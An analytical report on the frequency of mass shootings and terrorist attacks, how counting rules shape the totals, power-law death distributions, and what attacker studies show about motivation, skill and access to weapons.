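# How rare mass-violence attackers are, and whether motivation, capability or access limits them

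## What counts as a mass attack and what it means for one to be constrained

A mass attack is an attempt by a person or group outside government to kill several people in one event. Examples include public mass shootings, terrorist bombings, vehicle attacks, airliner crashes that pilots cause on purpose, and plots with chemical or biological weapons. Very few people ever attempt one, and it is hard to tell why. It may be that hardly anyone wants to, that some people want to but don't know how, or that they know how but can't get what they need. The answer matters for policy because a gun law, a police informant and a limit on what an AI chatbot will explain each affect a different obstacle, and removing an obstacle that stops almost nobody will have very little effect.

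The obstacles to a mass attack are a lack of motivation, capability or access, and this report uses each term in a fixed sense. Motivation is wanting to carry out a mass attack strongly enough to begin preparing one, so a violent fantasy that leads to no preparation does not count. Capability is the knowledge and skill that a given kind of attack requires, including skill that comes only with practice. Access is being able to obtain the weapons or materials and to reach the target. It does not include having instructions, which this report always calls "access to instructions", because someone can own a complete manual and still lack both the skill to follow it and the materials it calls for.

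An intended attack counts as a plot once there is some concrete preparation behind it. If the attacker goes on to physically try to harm the target, the plot becomes a launched attack, even if nobody gets hurt. If it ends earlier, usually because the authorities step in, it is a foiled plot. These definitions all depend on what the attacker tries to do, but most of the available data are based on how many people the attacker hit, so they fit the definitions poorly.

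### How the counting rule makes the count

Researchers have never agreed on how many victims make an attack a mass attack. From the 1980s to the early 2010s, they generally used a threshold of four people killed in a premeditated attack, according to The Trace (2024), a US news outlet that covers gun violence. Congress set the threshold for a "mass killing" at three deaths in a 2013 law, as PolitiFact notes. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, reviewed 44 studies of mass shootings and found that 48% used a definition of four or more people killed with a firearm in a public place, while 38% required only "multiple" victims.

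These choices change the totals greatly. The Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit, counts any incident in which gunfire injures or kills at least four people besides the shooter. In January, *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026), written for CNN, gave the archive's count for the United States in 2025 as 408. By July, Boschma and colleagues gave it as 407, since the archive keeps correcting its records. A database that the Associated Press and USA Today run with Northeastern University requires four deaths within 24 hours, by any weapon. According to Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025), the archive had listed 381 incidents for the year by early December 2025 and this database had listed 17, a ratio of about 22 to 1.

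Even the trend depends on the definition. *There's no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real*, a USA Today piece by the researcher who manages the Northeastern database, put the two-year fall in mass killings at 60% and the fall in mass shootings at nearly 40%. *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks* (2025) shows that the choice of threshold also changes how common such terrorism appears. Thresholds of one death and 25 deaths select very different sets of attacks. When the Global Terrorism Database, a worldwide record of attacks by non-state groups and individuals, first opened to the public, most of its attacks had killed nobody and 1% had killed 25 or more, according to Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths*.

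*Describing a "mass shooting"* (Booty, O'Dwyer and colleagues, 2019) compared the 2017 totals from four US sources, then applied a common rule of four or more deaths to all of them.

| Source | What it counts | Incidents in 2017 | Incidents with four or more killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive | Four or more people shot, gang and drug shootings included | 346 | 24 |
| FBI Supplementary Homicide Report | Four or more killed, as far as police agencies report them | 22 | 22 |
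| Everytown for Gun Safety | Four or more killed with a gun, in any place and for any motive | 18 | 18 |
| Mother Jones | Three or more killed indiscriminately in public, without gang crime or robbery | 11 | 5 |

The death threshold accounts for most of the difference, removing 322 of the archive's 346 incidents. Much of the remaining gap between 24 and 5 comes from cases Mother Jones excludes, such as a man killing his former partner and her children at home. Family killings are a large category. Axios reports that around 67% of the mass killings in the Northeastern database happened in or near people's homes, so counting only public attacks would exclude about two-thirds of them.

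Some of the disagreement comes from bad record-keeping. Everytown and the FBI file use the same threshold, yet Booty and colleagues found only ten incidents in both. The FBI file recorded seven deaths for an Arkansas shooting that killed one person and injured six, and it had no entry for the Texas church shooting that killed 27 that November.

Whether a count includes war zones and terrorism makes the largest difference in international comparisons. The criminologist Adam Lankford estimated that 31% of the world's mass shootings between 1966 and 2012 took place in the United States. John Lott, using the Global Terrorism Database, put the share at less than 1.43%. According to Booty and colleagues, the Washington Post found that part of the gap came from Lott's inclusion of terrorist attacks, and that his figures were much closer to Lankford's without them. The terrorism database leaves out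 state terrorism, lawful warfare, personal disputes and most US school shootings, according to Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks*. Adding a shooting database to a terrorism database would therefore count some mass attacks twice and miss others.

One alternative is to define the event by its target. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018) counts targeted violence in public or populated places, and its October 2026 update lists 518 US shootings since 1966. The Gun Violence Archive records almost that many in a single year.

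A rule based on deaths selects for successful attacks, which is a worse defect than inconsistency when studying what limits attackers. In 2025 a gunman attacked the Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis and killed two children. This was a mass attack by any sensible reading, but it does not appear among the 17 mass killings. A dataset that includes only attacks with at least four deaths leaves out many people who had the motive but lacked the skill or luck to kill that many, so it makes would-be attackers look more capable than they are.

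### The chain from population to deaths

A simple way to organise the obstacles is to multiply them:

**deaths per year = N × i × s × m × u × d**

N is the number of people in the population, and i (motivation) is the share who form an intent to attack in a given year. Of those, s (capability) is the share who have the skill; of those with the skill, m (access) is the share who obtain the means; and of those with the means, u is the share whom nobody stops, which depends mostly on other people, such as police, relatives who report a threat, and guards at the door. The last term, d, is the average number of deaths per attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies six factors in a similar way, but only for epidemics that lone actors cause deliberately.

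An invented example shows how the product is useful. Suppose that 100 people a year in some country form an intent to attack, of whom 90 could carry out a simple attack and one could carry out a complex one. If all 100 had a perfect instructor, the number who could carry out a simple attack would rise from 90 to 100, so instruction would add at most ten attacks, or 11%. The same instruction would raise the number who could carry out a complex attack from 1 to 100.

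If a share c of would-be attackers already gets past a step, the outcome is c times everything else in the chain. Because no share can exceed 1, easing that step while the rest stays fixed multiplies the outcome by at most 1/c. This ceiling is 1.11 for a step that 90% pass, 2 for one that half pass, and 100 for one that 1% pass. Help that raises the share only to c′ multiplies the outcome by c′/c. When two steps are eased together, their ceilings multiply, so if 10% pass one step and 20% pass the other, the outcome can grow by a factor of up to 10 × 5, or 50.

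A binding constraint is a step at which so many would-be attackers drop out that easing it would noticeably change the outcome. In the example, skill is a binding constraint for complex attacks but hardly limits simple ones, so whether capability is the bottleneck depends on the kind of attack. Several steps can be binding at once.

When 90% of people already pass a step, making it easier can raise the number of attacks only slightly, but making it harder can reduce the number a lot. Cutting the share who pass from 90% to 45%, for example, would halve the number of attacks. It is therefore consistent to believe that handing out more weapons would barely raise the number of attacks and that restricting weapons would cut it.

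Scarce materials or policing might limit the number of complex attacks, but the number could still rise a hundredfold. Suppose that 5% of the people with the skill can obtain the materials. The country would then have 0.05 complex attacks a year before the instructor arrives, or one every 20 years, and five a year afterwards. The shortage of materials keeps the number far below 100, but the increase is still a hundredfold. Righetti says of layered defences that removing one layer adds less risk when the others are strong. This is true of the number of attacks, but it doesn't hold for the ratio.

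The later step caps the ratio as well only if the newcomers do worse at it than the one person who was already capable. This is quite plausible, because the capable person may work in a laboratory and have an everyday reason to buy supplies, while the other 99 have none. Instruction then produces 99 people who know what to do but can't do it, so there are no additional attacks. Policing also caps the ratio if beginners draw more notice than a specialist does.

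### Where the product misleads

The Department of Homeland Security has long used the formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence", which bundles together the terms of the chain above. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations among its terms and treats attackers as fixed, although they adapt. Brown and Cox (2011) added in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that ignoring these correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of risks, and that a forecast of where attackers will strike can become wrong if attackers are able to use it.

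The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by contrast, found threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts. This conflicts with Cox's view less than it seems to, because the *Review* endorsed risk as a *function* of the three terms and left open what the function is, while Cox objects to multiplying them. The chain works well as a list of things to examine. It leads to errors when someone changes one factor and assumes that the others stay the same, or estimates a factor using a number from the wrong population.

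Skill and intent may be correlated. Suppose that in a population of a million, 1% have some rare skill and 100 people form an intent to attack each year. If skill and intent are unrelated, one of the 100 has the skill, so perfect instruction could multiply the number of skilled attackers by at most 100. If skilled people are ten times as likely as others to form the intent, about nine of the 100 have the skill, and the ceiling drops to about 11. If they are a tenth as likely, a skilled attacker appears about once a decade, and the ceiling is near 1,000. The share of skilled people in the general population is 1% in all three cases, but c should be the share among people who want to attack, which is much harder to estimate. Righetti's model gives people with more expertise a higher rate of intent, partly because several experts told him that such a weapon would be more salient to trained biologists.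 People who expect to succeed may also be more willing to try.

The ceiling can also fail because intent can respond to difficulty. If news of an easier method adds 30 people to the 100 would-be attackers in the earlier example, perfect instruction would make 130 people able to carry out a simple attack, where the ceiling allowed 100. The algebra was right, but the assumption that i would stay fixed was wrong. How much intent changes as attacks get easier is an empirical question, and anyone who quotes the 1/c ceiling as a hard limit is assuming that it doesn't change at all.

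Would-be attackers may also switch to another weapon, target or place when their first choice becomes harder, which is usually called displacement. Righetti suggests that many people would give up on a biological weapon within months, plausibly because they have easier options such as conventional explosives. Blocking the harder method then prevents a complex attack but may not reduce the number of attackers. Attackers can also switch to a deadlier method when it becomes easier. If 90 people a year carry out simple attacks that kill five people each, 450 people die. If 20 of those attackers switch to a method that kills 50 people per attack, deaths rise to 1,350, but the number of attacks stays at 90, so counting only attacks would miss the change.

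### Rates, and what a blank record allows one to conclude

The chain needs a base rate, meaning how often an event occurs in a stated population and period before anything is known about a particular person. Because populations differ in size and records differ in length, the natural unit is the person-year, which is one person observed for one year. Three attacks in five years among 10 million people come to three per 50 million person-years, or 0.06 per million. In the invented example, 100 would-be attackers in a country of 50 million would be two per million person-years. Righetti expresses intent in this unit so that he can compare bioterrorism with presidential assassination attempts, mass shootings and pilot suicides.

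A rate per person-year depends on which population is counted. If two pilots deliberately crash airliners over 20 years in a country with 100,000 pilots and 300 million residents, the rate is 1 per million pilot-years but about 0.0003 per million resident-years. Both are correct, but comparing the first with a shooting rate gives a ratio about 3,000 times larger than comparing the second. Person-years also treat ten people watched for one year as equal to one person watched for ten, which is misleading if attacks come in waves rather than at a steady rate.

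For the most ambitious kinds of attack, the count may be zero, but that still limits how high the rate is likely to be. If events arrive at a steady average of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n a year, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing n years without an event. Fifty years without an event are compatible with any rate up to 0.06 a year, or about one event every 17 years.

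Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from a new kind of operation, as a reminder that a complication nobody has seen yet can still happen. In their version n is the number of patients, and they warned that the rule should be used only when n is above about 30.

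The bound holds only under conditions that mass attacks may not fully meet. Someone must have kept records that would have included the event. The rate must also have been steady, so fifty years without an attack before a new technology appears are weak evidence about the decade after it. The bound also applies to all the steps of an attack combined. If no one has ever completed a certain kind of attack, the product of those steps is small, but we can't tell from the record alone whether people lacked the motive or the skill.

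*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against getting round this by putting a separate upper bound on each step and multiplying the bounds, because the pessimism compounds. Two steps with a bound of 5% each give a product of 0.25%, but the chance that both true values are that high is far below one in twenty. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for using prior information when the count is zero. For mass attacks, that would mean the record of people who tried and failed, since a plot that failed at the skill stage is evidence about motive and skill separately.

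## How often mass attacks happen and how many people they kill

Public mass shootings in the United States are unusually well recorded. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) counts 198 from 1966 to 2025, in which 202 shooters killed 1,410 people. The count comes from the Violence Project's database, which covers shootings that killed at least four people, mainly in public, and excludes those that arose from a robbery or a domestic dispute. The US population averaged about 270 million over those 60 years, which gives roughly 16 billion person-years and a rate of 0.012 attacks per million person-years. At that rate, a city of a million people would see one about every 80 years. The Violence Project (2026) warns that such a low base rate makes predictive modelling problematic.

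The Northeastern University database, which also includes killings at home and with other weapons, gives a higher rate. MPR News' *Mass killings in 2025 in the U.S. hit the lowest level* (2025) reported 17 mass killings from the database by 2 December, which comes to about 0.05 per million person-years. Most of the gap disappears once the definitions match. A third of those killings happen away from homes, and almost 80% of that third involve firearms, according to USA Today. Counting only these gives a rate of about 0.013, almost exactly the Violence Project's long-run figure.

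The 2025 total was the lowest since 2006, but the criminologist James Alan Fox told MPR News that the fall may just be a return to the average. Chance alone would move a yearly count of 17 by about four in either direction, so one low year is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

Many public shootings kill fewer than four people. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026), which uses a looser definition, lists 20 incidents in 2025, all by men acting alone, with 36 people killed and 97 injured. That is about 0.06 attacks per million person-years. With 36 deaths in total, at most nine of the attacks could have killed four or more people, so at least 11 of the 20 were below the usual threshold of four deaths.

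Other countries have far fewer of these attacks per person than the United States. *Estimating the Global Prevalence of Mass Public Shootings*, by the criminologist Duwe, uses a statistical model to estimate that the United States had between 16% and 26% of the world's mass public shootings from 1976 to 2012, counting only those in which four or more people were shot dead within 24 hours. This range falls between Lankford's and Lott's estimates. Since the United States has about 4% of the world's people, its rate per person would be between 4.6 and 8.4 times the rate in the rest of the world.

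A comparison with richer and politically similar countries gives much the same result. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Public Mass Shootings Around the World* found 109 attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2022 and 35 in 35 comparable countries, which together have twice the US population. The US rate was about 0.015 attacks per million person-years, roughly six times the rate of 0.0024 in the other countries. The United States had 76% of the attacks but 70% of the deaths, so the average attack in the other countries killed about a third more people. One or two very deadly attacks among the 35 could account for that difference.

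### Terrorism worldwide

Terrorist attacks are much more common than public mass shootings. The Global Terrorism Database holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023), whose series ends in 2021. That is roughly 0.7 attacks per million person-years, based on about 300 billion person-years. If the share that killed 25 or more people is still near the 1% reported when the database first opened, the rate for attacks of that size is about 0.007 per million person-years, but the share may well have changed as the database grew. The database counts dead attackers in its death tolls, so a suicide bomber who kills nobody else still appears as one death.

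*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 28,445 attacks between 1968 and June 2006, taken from the records of a US institute for the prevention of terrorism. Of these, 10,878 injured or killed somebody, 9,101 (32%) killed somebody, and 547 (1.9%) killed 12 or more people.

The choice of threshold can strongly affect the rate. In the older dataset, raising the threshold from one death to 12 removes 94% of the deadly attacks and lowers the rate from 0.05 to 0.003 per million person-years. *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates* examined the choice of threshold in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2020. It also finds that some characteristics of countries and groups matter for both ordinary and mass-casualty attacks, while others matter for only one.

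| Source | What an attack must do to count | Period | Attacks | Attacks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Densley, United States | Kill four or more with firearms, mainly in public | 1966–2025 | 198 | 0.012 |
| MPR News, United States | Kill four or more, anywhere, with any weapon | 2025, to 2 December | 17 | 0.05 |
| Rockefeller Institute of Government, United States | Be a targeted shooting in a public or populated place | 2025 | 20 | 0.06 |
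| Clauset and colleagues, worldwide | Be a terrorist attack that kills at least one | 1968–2006 | 9,101 | 0.05 |
| Clauset and colleagues, worldwide | Be a terrorist attack that kills 12 or more | 1968–2006 | 547 | 0.003 |

The two worldwide rates are probably too low. Clauset and colleagues say the dataset missed many domestic attacks before 1998, and it ends before the worst years of the wars in Iraq and Syria. Rates also differ enormously between countries at war and countries at peace, so the worldwide average of 0.003 is not an estimate of the risk in any particular place.

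### What one person has done with each method

A lone attacker can kill dozens of people without an advanced weapon. The table shows, for each of four methods, one of the deadliest attacks by a single person.

| Method | Attack | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm | Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 69 |
| Vehicle | Nice, France, 2016 | 86 |
| Arson | Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 192 |
| Explosive | Shijiazhuang, China, 2001 | 108 |

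Some of these cases need caveats. The Nice driver was alone in the lorry, but a French court later convicted associates of his. The Shijiazhuang figure comes from the Chinese authorities. In Daegu, failures in the emergency response on the subway greatly increased the number of deaths. The table omits the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, because the bomber had an accomplice.

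The table is a poor guide to which method is most dangerous in general, because each entry is the deadliest of many attempts and some methods have been tried more often than others. The deadliest shooting in the Violence Project's database killed 60 people, but the average is 7.1, and it would be lower if the database included shootings with fewer than four deaths.

In the data on terrorist attacks that Clauset and colleagues used, explosives killed or injured an average of 19 people per attack, fire 17, firearms four and knives two, counting only attacks that hurt someone. Organised groups carried out many of those attacks, so the averages don't show how many people a lone beginner would kill or injure.

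Two attackers each tried both a simple method and a more complicated one on the same day. In Norway in July 2011, a far-right lone actor killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo's government district, then killed 69 in a shooting at a Labour Party youth camp on Utøya (Bjørgo and Jupskås, 2021, *The Long-Term Impacts of Attacks*). In New Orleans in January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd and killed 14 people (Benda and Doctor, 2025). He had also planned to use improvised bombs, which investigators later found in his vehicle and nearby. In both cases the simpler method caused most or all of the deaths. Two cases prove little, but they fit the idea that lack of skill limits complex attacks far more than simple ones.

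### The heavy tail

Deaths per attack vary so much that the average is a poor guide to how many people any one attack kills. The 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks in the older dataset killed an average of 4.35 people each, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the numbers spread) of 31.6. The deadliest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, more than 600 times the average.

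Clauset and colleagues found that the larger attacks follow a power law, which means that multiplying the number of deaths by a given factor always makes such attacks rarer by the same proportion. For attacks that killed at least 12 people, the chance that one killed x or more is:

**P(X ≥ x) = (x / 12)^(−1.38)**

The published exponent of 2.38 (standard error 0.06) is for the frequency of attacks with exactly x deaths. The exponent for attacks with x deaths or more is one lower, at 1.38.

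The formula predicts that attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times rarer, because ten to the power of 1.38 is about 24. The 547 attacks in the tail, which each killed 12 or more people, should therefore include about 23 with at least 120 deaths and about one with at least 1,200. Changing the exponent by one standard error either way gives a factor between 21 and 28.

Under the power law, an attack ten times deadlier than one already far above the average is uncommon, whereas under a bell curve it would be almost impossible. For a record of this size, the formula predicts 0.3 attacks as deadly as the one on New York, or about a one-in-four chance of at least one. Clauset and colleagues conclude that such attacks are not statistical outliers and don't need a different kind of explanation from smaller ones. The first claim is fair, but the second is too strong, because two attacks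 can lie on the same curve even if one took years to organise and the other took an afternoon.

The pattern might come from competition between attackers and the state, an explanation that Clauset and colleagues proposed. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) sets it out alongside a rival one. In a simple version, the harm a plot could do grows exponentially with preparation, at a rate g, while the share of plots that the authorities have not yet stopped shrinks exponentially, at a rate h. A plot needs ln(x)/g more time to become x times as harmful, and the share that survive that long is e^(−h ln(x)/g), which equals x^(−h/g). This is a power law with exponent h/g. An exponent of 1.38 would mean that the authorities stop plots at 1.38 times the rate at which the plots' potential harm grows. More ambitious plots would be more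 likely to be stopped because they give the police more time.

In the competing explanation, terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law, and the severity of attacks is assumed to increase with cell size. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the lone attackers in the table, each of whom killed more people than most groups ever do. There is little direct evidence for either mechanism, and according to the 2009 paper, very little is known about the social and political processes involved.

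### How well the power law fits

The power law appears to fit the data well over the whole period. Clauset and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the observed deaths, and they rejected the log-normal distribution, another heavy-tailed curve. They did not test other heavy-tailed curves, and they treated attacks as independent while admitting that many are not. When they fitted two-year periods separately, only 41% of the periods matched the power law closely.

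Clauset reanalyzed the same deaths with Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), using a test that compares the curves directly. The power law remained plausible, but the data could not rule out the log-normal, which had earlier been rejected. The tail contains 547 attacks, but only a handful killed more than a few hundred people, so several curves fit the data closely. The curves diverge for attacks deadlier than any on record, where planners would most like to know which one is right.

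A longer list of attacks also casts some doubt on whether the power law holds for the deadliest attacks. Johnston's Archive's *Selected terrorist attacks and related incidents worldwide*, a personal and incomplete compilation covering 1880 to 2024, contains 958 terrorist attacks with at least 20 deaths, 141 with at least 100 and six with at least 500. Starting from the 141, an exponent of 1.38 predicts about 15 attacks with at least 500 deaths, more than twice the number listed. Gaps in the list are unlikely to explain the shortfall, since a compiler would probably not miss an attack that killed 500 people. The frequency of attacks may fall faster at the highest death tolls, perhaps because few places that an attacker can reach hold so many people.

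The exponent also differs between richer and poorer countries. Clauset and colleagues counted deaths and injuries together and found that attacks with ten times as many casualties were about 32 times rarer in poorer countries, but only about 10 times rarer in the 30 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. The OECD countries had just 11% of the attacks that hurt anybody, but their attacks were more likely to be very large. Clauset and colleagues suspect that politics explains this more than technology does, because eight countries account for 84% of the OECD's attacks.

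These doubts matter most for estimating the probability of an attack deadlier than any so far. They matter much less for the claim that the tail is heavy, since a log-normal distribution that fits the same data also puts a large share of the deaths in a few attacks.

### Why a few attacks outweigh many

*Understanding and Combating Mass Casualty Terrorism (MCT)*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, finds that mass-casualty attacks cause a share of casualties far out of proportion to their number. The United States is an extreme case. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* counts 3,577 people killed by terrorists on US soil between 1975 and 2025, of whom 2,977 died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The total is about 0.25 deaths per million person-years, nearly three times the death rate from mass public shootings. Without the 11 September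 attacks, the terrorism rate falls to 0.04, about half the mass-shooting rate.

Mass public shootings killed an average of 23.5 people a year between 1966 and 2025. Twice as many shootings in each of the 51 years that Cato covers would have killed about 1,200 more people, which is 40% of the toll of a single extreme event, the 11 September attacks.

The power law supports the same point without relying on one case. Among attacks that kill at least 12 people, an exponent of 1.38 implies that the deadliest tenth cause about 53% of the deaths and the deadliest hundredth cause about 28%. These attacks kill 44 people on average, but half kill fewer than 20. A short record will usually contain no extreme event, so its average will usually be too low.

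If attackers became somewhat better at killing large numbers of people, so that the exponent fell from 1.38 to 1.25 while the number of attacks stayed the same, average deaths per attack would rise from 44 to 60. That would add as many deaths as a 38% increase in the number of attacks. But among 100 attacks, the expected number with 120 or more deaths would rise only from about four to between five and six. That change is too small to distinguish from chance, so a serious worsening could go on for years before it appeared in the statistics.

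Mass public shootings have a much thinner tail than terrorism. The deadliest shooting in the Violence Project's database accounts for 60 of 1,410 deaths, or about 4%, so the total depends heavily on the number of attackers and less on the worst single event. Most of the change in shooting deaths comes from changes in the number of attacks, while for terrorism the average number of deaths per attack (d in the chain from population to deaths) can outweigh every other term.

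The number of attacks and the number of deaths in each attack may also have different causes. Clauset and colleagues took a model that uses political and economic conditions to predict how many terrorist attacks a country suffers, and applied it to the number of deaths in each attack, but it never predicted as many as ten. They also found that smaller attacks had become relatively more frequent after 1998, while the frequency of the most severe ones had hardly changed. A forecast of how many people will attack is therefore not enough to predict how many will die.

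## Who commits mass attacks

Most of what researchers know about attackers comes from four bodies of work. The National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) summarises life histories of 172 shooters between 1966 and 2019, taken from Peterson and Densley's Violence Project database. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 attackers from 2016 to 2020, whatever weapon they used. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) uses police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places between 2000 and 2013. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) covers 119 terrorists who acted alone, and *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compares 125 such terrorists with members of the general public.

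| Study | Attackers | Which attacks count | Male | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Justice | 172 | Public shootings that killed four or more | 97.7% | 34.1 |
| U.S. Secret Service | 180 | Attacks with any weapon that harmed three or more in public or semi-public places | 96% | 34 |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 | Public shootings, without fights that escalated | 94% | 37.8 |
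| Clemmow and colleagues | 125 | Ideological attacks that one person planned or carried out | 97.6% | 33.6 |

The most consistent finding in the research is that nearly all attackers are men, but this does little to identify them, because half of the population is male. If 97% of attackers are men, a man is about twice as likely to attack as the average person, so a rate of one attacker per million people would mean about two per million men. Attackers' ages vary widely. The 180 attackers the Secret Service studied were between 14 and 87 years old, and 107 of them were under 35.

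### Crisis, suicide and mental illness

Over 80% of the shooters in the Violence Project database were in crisis before they attacked. But "crisis" is a loose term, and the researchers applied it knowing that the person had gone on to kill. Silver and colleagues were stricter, counting a source of stress only if it had more than a minimal effect on the shooter and left a trace in writings, records or conversations. The shooters they studied had an average of 3.6 such stressors in the year before the attack. Mental health problems affected 62% of them, money troubles 49% and trouble at work 35%.

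Many attackers are also suicidal, though the exact share is unclear. The National Institute of Justice reports that 30% of the shooters were suicidal before the attack and another 39% during it. The Violence Prevention Project's *Research Summary*, a newer page from the same project, since renamed, reports that 70% made suicidal statements or attempts before the shooting. That figure appears to be the sum of the two older ones. If so, it wrongly includes the 39% who were suicidal only during the attack.

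In the FBI's files, 30 of the 63 shooters had been suicidal at some point, five had not, and there was too little evidence to judge the other 28. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 92%. At least 21 of the 63, or a third, were suicidal within a year of the attack, compared with the roughly 4% of American adults who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015.

Of the shooters in the Violence Project database, 38% killed themselves at the scene and police killed another 20%. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone who does not expect to survive, and such an attacker needs less capability because they do not have to plan an escape.

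The figures for mental illness are even less settled. Silver and colleagues verified a diagnosis for 25% of their shooters and could not establish whether another 37% had one. The Secret Service found a diagnosis for 24% of its attackers. The Violence Prevention Project gives 62% on its summary page and 70% on its *Research Database* page. The studies cover different attackers, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as a diagnosis and how thoroughly the researchers could check for one.

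A psychiatric diagnosis is poor evidence of danger, since over half of Americans will receive one in their lifetime, according to an estimate cited by the Secret Service. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions or hearing voices, distinguishes attackers more clearly. The Secret Service found psychotic symptoms in 28% of the attackers it studied, whereas about 3.5% of the population has a psychotic disorder. But these symptoms contributed to the motive in only 14% of the attacks, and the National Institute of Justice reports that psychosis played the primary role for 10% of shooters.

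### Grievance and ideology

Personal grievances are the most common motive. The Secret Service found one behind 51% of attacks, usually a feud, a failed relationship or a dispute at work. Ideology or prejudice played a part in 18%, and another 18% had no identified motive. Silver and colleagues identified a grievance in 79% of their 63 cases, and it was mainly about ideology or hatred of a group in only four.

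A quarter of the attackers the Secret Service studied held hateful or conspiratorial beliefs, but these were not always connected to the attack. In *Shooting Alone*, Gill, Silver and colleagues examined 115 people who committed mass murder alone in the United States between 1990 and 2014, and concluded that personal, political and social causes usually coincide. Classifying each attacker by a single motive hides much of this overlap.

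School shooters stand out most clearly from other attackers. According to the National Institute of Justice, 92% of those who attacked primary or secondary schools as students were suicidal, and over 80% of school shooters stole their guns from relatives. School shooters also seem to plan at length, according to a profile by Peterson and Densley's team, reported in Vice's *Nearly all mass shooters since 1966 have had four things in common*. Of the eight shooters under 18 in the FBI's sample, seven attacked their current or former school.

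Workplace attackers are more likely to act on a specific dispute, often with a recent trigger. Three of the attackers the Secret Service studied had lost or left a job on the day of the attack. Workplaces were the most common setting in the Violence Project database, with 31% of shootings, but employment problems have become a less frequent motive since the 1970s. The National Institute of Justice describes this as the only statistically significant change in motives over that time.

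Lone-actor terrorists, unlike both groups, have a public cause. Horgan told the National Institute of Justice that the 119 terrorists fell into three categories: religious extremists, right-wing and anti-government extremists, and people with a single issue such as animal protection. He and his co-authors found no uniform profile, and many, though not all, of the terrorists were socially isolated.

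Some researchers think that the similarities matter more than these categories. Lankford compared terrorist, rampage, workplace and school attacks in the United States between 1990 and 2010. He included only attacks that involved suicide attempts, according to *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a systematic review. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* reports that he found most differences between the attackers to be superficial, and that a crisis commonly preceded the attack in all four groups. However, some of this similarity comes from the study's design, because many people who attempt suicide are in crisis, whatever their motive for the attack.

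Later work has not depended on that restriction. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* cites several studies in which different types of lone attacker developed through similar social and psychological processes. The groups probably resemble each other in how they come to want to attack but differ in whom they blame, where they attack and how they get a weapon.

### Planning time and weapons

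Few attackers act on a sudden impulse. Silver and colleagues distinguished planning, which includes deciding to attack and choosing a target, from preparing, which they defined as obtaining weapons and equipment. Of the 34 shooters whose planning time they could estimate, 26 (77%) had planned for a week or longer. If the other 29, whose planning time is unknown, all planned for less than a week, the share would fall to 41%. Preparing was quicker, and 46% of the shooters whose preparation time was known spent a week or longer on it.

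Some attackers prepare much faster. The Secret Service's data include 50 attacks for which investigators or reporters had established when the attacker got a gun. In 19 of these, the attacker got it within a month of the attack, and in three, on the same day.

Most attackers had little trouble getting a gun. Silver and colleagues found that 40% of the shooters they studied bought one legally for the attack and 35% already had one. Another 11% borrowed or took a gun from someone they knew, 6% stole one and 2% bought one illegally. The Violence Project similarly found that 77% bought at least some of their guns legally, excluding the third of cases in which researchers could not confirm the source.

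The Secret Service found more illegal access to guns. Federal law barred 38 of its 133 gun users (29%) from having a firearm, and at least one gun was illegally acquired in 23% of the shootings. This may be because its attackers were a more criminal group, since 64% had a criminal history, while 35% of the adults in the FBI sample had a conviction. These figures don't show how many people gave up because they could not get a gun, since the samples include only people who attacked.

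Reaching the target was often easy too, because many attackers already had a reason to be there. In the FBI's sample, 73% of attackers had a connection to the site, compared with 55% in Peterson and Densley's latest figures and 47% in the Secret Service's. Employees and students already know the building, which probably explains why Silver and colleagues found that only 14% of the shooters they studied had approached or watched the target beforehand.

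### How much skill attackers needed

The studies contain far more about motivation than about skill. Silver and colleagues coded 104 variables for each shooter, and the subjects they list include stress, grievances, mental health and planning, but not competence. The closest measure of skill is military service, which is crude because many military jobs involve little combat training. Of the Violence Project's shooters, 28.5% had served in the military, as had 24% of the adults in the FBI's sample. The Secret Service found that 17% of attackers had served in the military or worked as a police officer or security guard. So roughly three-quarters or more of the attackers had no such background.

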